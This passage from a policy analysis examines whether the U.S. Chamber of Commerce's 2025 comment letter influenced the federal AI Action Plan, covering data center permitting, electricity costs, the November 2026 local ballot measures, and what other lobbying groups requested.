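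Larger changes to permitting require legislation. Paige Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, said of the plan that "only so much of this can be done by executive power alone". In December 2025 the House passed two bills that the Chamber supported, the PERMIT Act and the SPEED Act. The first would ease clean water permitting, according to the Chamber, and the second would change environmental reviews under NEPA. The Chamber then urged the Senate to act as well (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). In September 2026 it was still warning that "outdated permitting" could drive data center investment elsewhere (Guittard, 2026).

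### Who pays for the power

The Chamber's 2026 technology program has a section called "Defending Data Centers", which was not in the 2025 program. In the web version, C_TEC's Crenshaw acknowledged "increased antagonism" toward data centers over energy and the environment. In *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities*, the Chamber promised reports on the benefits of data centers and said these concerns "must be addressed", but it named no specific rule or standard for doing so.

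The most common complaint about data centers is their effect on electricity bills. When a utility builds lines and substations for a data center, regulators may let it recover the cost from all its customers. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, Dominion Energy proposed a base-rate increase in February 2025 that would add about $8.51 a month to a typical household's bill. New infrastructure for data centers was one of several causes, according to the Kansas Department of Commerce (2026).

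A new data center can also hold bills down, because a large customer helps pay for the existing grid. The effect depends on how much has to be built and how regulators divide the cost. Axios' *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding that from 2019 to 2025, many states with big new sources of demand had small price increases or decreases. But researchers writing in Fortune (2026) found that retail prices rose by about 5% after a data center began operating, or $7.50 on a monthly bill of $150. They were less sure of this result than of their others, because most utilities serve several counties, and because weather and regulation also affect prices. The evidence doesn't show that data centers explain most of the recent rise in bills, or that they cost their neighbors nothing.

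In July 2026 the Chamber endorsed President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which data center operators would cover the electricity costs of their own facilities, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Supports White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge for Data Centers* (2026). The Chamber's Neil Bradley said that operators "should pay their own way". That principle is easy to apply to a substation that serves one campus, but much harder to apply to a regional transmission line or to the higher wholesale prices that everyone pays when demand grows faster than supply. State regulators decide most of these questions. The House has passed a bill that would require them to consider charging data centers for the costs but let them decide against it, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).

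### Water, air and jobs

The Chamber has changed its tone on water. In May 2026 talking points labeled "For Coalition Use Only", it advised supporters to say that water reuse sharply reduces consumption and that operators commit to "binding, verified limits" in regions short of water (U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026)). In March 2025, the coalition argued that agencies should not use NEPA to make developers reduce environmental harm unless another law requires it. The two positions are compatible if operators accept limits voluntarily or local governments impose them. But a community would need a permit condition or a contract to enforce such a promise.

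Concerns about air pollution are harder to reconcile with the Action Plan. Backup generators mostly burn diesel, and some would run more often under the plan's suggestion to use existing backup power to support the grid during peak demand. The plan also recommends "streamlining or reducing" regulations under the Clean Air Act. These measures could speed up construction or make the grid more reliable, but they could also expose people living nearby to more pollution.

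The talking points also credit data centers with 4.7 million jobs. That figure includes construction and the supply chain, so it is little help in estimating how many permanent jobs one data center would bring to a town. The talking points suggest answering objections to tax breaks by saying that these are usually state sales tax exemptions and don't affect local revenue. That isn't true everywhere, because many cities and counties collect their own sales tax.

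### The November 2026 votes

More than 100 communities have passed moratoriums on data centers, according to Brookings. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause construction of large AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws on AI safety, worker protections and the environment.

On November 3, voters in 38 cities, counties and other jurisdictions voted on 41 measures to limit data centers. Twenty-one were in Ohio, including one in Sunbury that could threaten a $2 billion Amazon project (EconoTimes, *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth*, 2026). The day after the vote, opponents were on track to win 40 of the 41 (Merino, *Anti-data center ballot measures on track to go 40-1*, 2026). Voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers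 were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026).

Measures usually reach the ballot in places where opposition is already organized, so the result doesn't measure national opinion. But the issue also helped candidates in larger races. Democrats who had campaigned on reining in data centers won races for Congress and governor, according to Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026).

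The Action Plan's permitting measures do little to help developers against such votes because they speed up federal approvals, and cities and counties control zoning on private land. A developer with a NEPA exclusion and a nationwide wetlands permit still can't build where the local zoning code bans data centers.

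## Did the letter influence the Action Plan?

The letter probably had little influence on the Action Plan. The Chamber and the White House agreed on a lot, but the administration held most of these views before Quaadman sent the letter, and many other groups asked for the same things. The Chamber's most distinctive request, a new assistant secretary of commerce, is not in the plan. The letter may still have had some influence, which would be hard to detect because the government could reuse comments without attribution.

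### What the Chamber claimed

In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) statement on July 23, the day the plan came out, Neil Bradley praised it for tackling "conflicting state-level laws and activist-driven overreach", speeding up permits and securing reliable energy. He didn't claim that the Chamber had shaped the plan. A note under his statement mentions only that the Chamber had submitted comments in March.

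Richards (2025) went further on August 1, writing that many of the "core principles" in the March submission "are reflected in the final plan". This claim of agreement is largely true. He didn't say that the administration took the principles from the Chamber, though members who pay the Chamber to lobby could easily read his statement that way.

Richards listed four measures from the plan:

- **OSTP asks the public which federal rules hinder AI.** This is the closest to a specific request. Quaadman had called for an inventory of existing law, but its purpose was to find gaps.
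- **Agencies revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI.** This is a general aim that the Chamber shared with most business groups.
- **Agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds.** The Chamber wanted to end the state patchwork, but no known Chamber document from before the plan proposes using federal funding to do it.
- **The government reviews past FTC investigations and orders.** Lighter regulation is again a shared aim, with no known earlier request from the Chamber for this review.

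All four come from the plan's short section on red tape. Richards didn't mention the NAIRR, the shared computing program for researchers, which is a better match than any of the four. He also used the article to argue for a "learning period", the moratorium that the Senate had rejected a month earlier.

### The administration's earlier views

The letter influenced the plan if the plan would have been different without it. Agreement between the two doesn't show this by itself. If a lobby asks for a tax cut and gets one from a president who campaigned on tax cuts, the lobby may have made no difference. Better evidence would be a measure in the plan that the Chamber requested, that few others requested, and that the administration hadn't already favored.

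The plan's general direction does not show that the letter influenced it. Trump's January order and Vance's February speech both came before the letter, and Quaadman quoted both. The first two notes in Chiang's copy of the plan cite the same order and speech. Similar wording in the two documents would therefore be expected even if nobody at the White House had read the letter.

One of Richards's four measures also has an older source. The plan tells agencies to revise or repeal rules "consistent with" Executive Order 14192, a general order on deregulation that Trump signed on January 31, six weeks before the letter.

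The White House probably influenced some of what commenters wrote. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) reported in March that common themes in the submissions matched the administration's "optimistic, pro-industry stance". Commenters had good reason to write this way because OSTP had already told them the plan's purpose in its notice.

The Chamber kept doing this after the plan came out. In its October comment to OSTP, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) quoted a passage from the plan on why important sectors are slow to adopt AI. The plan gives several reasons, including distrust of the technology, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, but the Chamber's quotation includes only regulation.

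This explanation has two limits. The January order set a direction but gave few details, so the letter could still have affected particular measures. And the administration's views in January may partly reflect years of business lobbying. Michael Kratsios, who ran OSTP when it released the plan, was the government's chief technology officer during Trump's first term, when the Chamber published the original version of its AI principles. If the Chamber persuaded anyone then, the 2025 letter added little to its earlier lobbying.

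### What other groups asked for

IFP provides the best overview of the competition for OSTP's attention. About 93% of the 10,068 published submissions came from individuals. More than 90% of those were very short, negative and without policy substance, and around 95% concerned AI and copyright. IFP therefore focused on the 721 submissions from organizations. It used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them, an average of six to seven per organization, and tagged each with one or more of 20 topics.

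Infrastructure accounted for 1,129 recommendations, nearly a quarter of the total. Industry associations tended to focus on infrastructure and deregulation, so the Chamber's general message was typical of such groups.

These numbers are approximate, because an AI system can split one request into two or miss a request, and IFP's article gives no error rate. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), compared how two AI models sorted submissions. The models' labels matched about 99% of the time for the kind of institution that wrote a comment, but only about 85% of the time for the comment's outlook on AI. IFP's count of organizations is therefore probably more reliable than its count of topics. Neither count shows how many groups made exactly the same request as the Chamber.

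Assessing the letter's influence requires comparing individual submissions. Just Security found that the ones it reviewed shared several themes, including federal preemption and energy for AI. Four submissions are especially useful for comparison: those from Business Roundtable, which represents more than 200 chief executives; TechNet, which represents technology companies; OpenAI; and the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies.

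| Group | Request on state AI laws | Request on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Business Roundtable | A federal AI law with "strong preemption" | Faster permits for data centers and their power supply |
| TechNet | A moratorium on state laws about developing the most advanced models, until national standards exist | Faster permits, and more federal authority over interstate power lines |
| OpenAI | Relief from state rules on the security of advanced models, for companies that let the government review theirs | Government support for investment |
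| Abundance Institute | An executive order against the patchwork, with loss of federal funds for some states | Faster grid connections and permits |

Business Roundtable recommended almost exactly the Chamber's method for federal rules, which was to look for gaps in existing regulation and fill them with narrow rules based on risk. TechNet (2025) made much the same argument on March 11, three days before the Chamber published its letter. The Chamber traces this method to its own 2023 commission, but by 2025 it was standard advice from business groups, and OSTP could have taken it from any of them.

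According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI proposed that companies volunteer for federal review in exchange for protection from liability and from some state rules. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that not having to "go through the state stuff" should be part of the incentive.

It is less clear whether the Chamber's letter asked for preemption. Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely, including the Chamber's, and put it among the trade associations that champion preemption, but their supporting quotation comes from another association, the Business Software Alliance. Fisher Phillips did not put the Chamber in that group. If the letter did ask for preemption, so did many others.

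Other groups are also more likely sources of the plan's data center measures. Business Roundtable and TechNet both explicitly asked for faster data center permits, while the Chamber's headings don't mention data centers. IFP found that organizations had also recommended leasing federal land for data centers and expanding the use of exclusions from environmental review. Both ideas are in the plan.

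The number of people making a request doesn't fully explain whether the plan adopted it. IAPP's *AI in every home*, which compared the plan with comments from 755 organizations, reports that thousands of individuals wrote about copyright but that the plan doesn't mention it. The administration seems to have chosen mostly comments that fit its existing views.

### Distinctive proposals

The clearest sign that a comment may have influenced the plan involves True Ventures, a venture capital firm. Carvão and colleagues report that it proposed an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center", where organizations would share intelligence about cyber threats. The plan calls for the Department of Homeland Security to set up a center with the same name. This match is evidence of influence but not proof, because banks and electric utilities have long had centers with similar names, so officials could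 have thought of it themselves.

The Abundance Institute's *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith, 2025) proposed an "Anti-Patchwork Executive Order" on the same day that the Chamber published its letter. Under that order, agencies would explain when a state's AI rules made it ineligible for federal money, including money from the BEAD broadband program. The Action Plan's funding condition is close to this proposal, and closer to it than to anything the Chamber is known to have proposed. Trump's December 2025 order is closer still, because it also uses BEAD.

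Chilson and Smith also wanted the Justice Department to support lawsuits against state AI laws, and the December order created a task force to bring such suits. They wanted to rename the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Standards Institute, and by July it had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The administration ignored some of the Abundance Institute's other ideas, such as exempting federal contractors from state AI rules that interfere with their work. The funding idea was also circulating in Congress by June, when Senate Republicans tied the proposed moratorium to federal broadband money. IAPP says the plan's version takes the moratorium as far as possible without legislation. So the Abundance Institute may not have been the source either, but it is a more likely source than the Chamber. The Chamber welcomed the December order after another group had sketched a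 similar one.

The Chamber's distinctive proposals were less successful. The plan leaves out the proposal for an Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Emerging Technology, which would have been the easiest to trace to the Chamber because few other groups had any reason to ask for that post.

IAPP lists a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI among the common requests that the plan left out. Privacy and risk-based governance are two of the letter's eleven headings. The omission of high-risk safeguards matters more for Richards's claim, because regulating according to risk is about the closest thing the Chamber has to a core principle. The plan has the restraint the Chamber wanted, but little of the risk-based method for deciding when a new rule is justified.

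According to Carvão and colleagues, the Chamber supported targeted export controls to "limit adversary access to critical technologies" but warned that excessive ones would put American companies at a disadvantage. IAPP found that the plan emphasized export controls more than the commenters had.

If the letter influenced the plan, it most likely did so on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. According to Carvão and colleagues, Quaadman recommended investing in the NAIRR to support "the open-source ecosystem". In the text published by AGORA, the plan's NAIRR measures are in its section on open models. The same section includes a measure for the Commerce Department to bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use such models. The letter emphasized both open-source AI and small businesses, and few of the other large lobbies emphasized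 small firms as much.

But the letter and the plan still overlap only in theme. In the known parts of the letter, the Chamber doesn't ask the Commerce Department to do this. Meta and IBM also argued strongly for open models, and IFP counted 156 recommendations on the subject. Many groups also asked for the NAIRR, which already existed as a pilot program. The Chamber may have strengthened these requests somewhat, but the plan would probably have included the NAIRR anyway.

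### What the Chamber didn't ask for

Some parts of the plan clearly came from elsewhere. One is the instruction that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework. Quaadman had called for adherence to that framework, Business Roundtable wanted other federal guidance to be consistent with it, and TechNet wanted lawmakers to use it as a model. None of them is known to have asked for these deletions. The Chamber was following the administration when it called in October for the framework to be revised to fit the plan.

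The plan also calls for federal agencies to buy advanced language models only from companies that keep them objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". A company selling a chatbot to an agency would have to satisfy officials about the chatbot's answers on political subjects, but the plan doesn't explain how. The plan doesn't bind agencies, but an executive order Trump signed the same day made this requirement mandatory.

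IAPP found that only a few commenting organizations made "woke AI" a priority. The Chamber had little obvious reason to want the rule, since it generally prefers voluntary standards to government judgments about products. The rule is good evidence that the administration was willing to put its own priorities in the plan without much demand from business.

### What records could show

The government has credited the commenters only as a group. In a charter for a January 2026 hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) wrote that the plan "incorporates the feedback from more than 10,000 public comments". This can't be true in any strong sense, because most of those comments complained about copyright.

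Such vague credit is common. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, found that an earlier American report on open models mentioned public comments without showing how they had affected it. Colombia's government said that citizens had improved its AI roadmap, but it published the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content intact. Australia did better, linking public concerns to specific measures such as a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. If OSTP had published something similar, it would be much easier to tell which comments influenced the Action Plan.

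Lobbying disclosures would help only a little. Organizations that lobby the federal government must report the issues they worked on, the agencies they contacted and how much they spent, but not what they said or how officials responded. A filing that named OSTP would show that the Chamber had contacted an office that helped write the plan, which would be expected.

Calendars, emails and drafts of the plan would be much better evidence. If an early draft had no measure on open models for small businesses, and OSTP added one shortly after meeting with the Chamber, that would be a good reason to credit the Chamber with the change, though the meeting might have mattered more than the letter.
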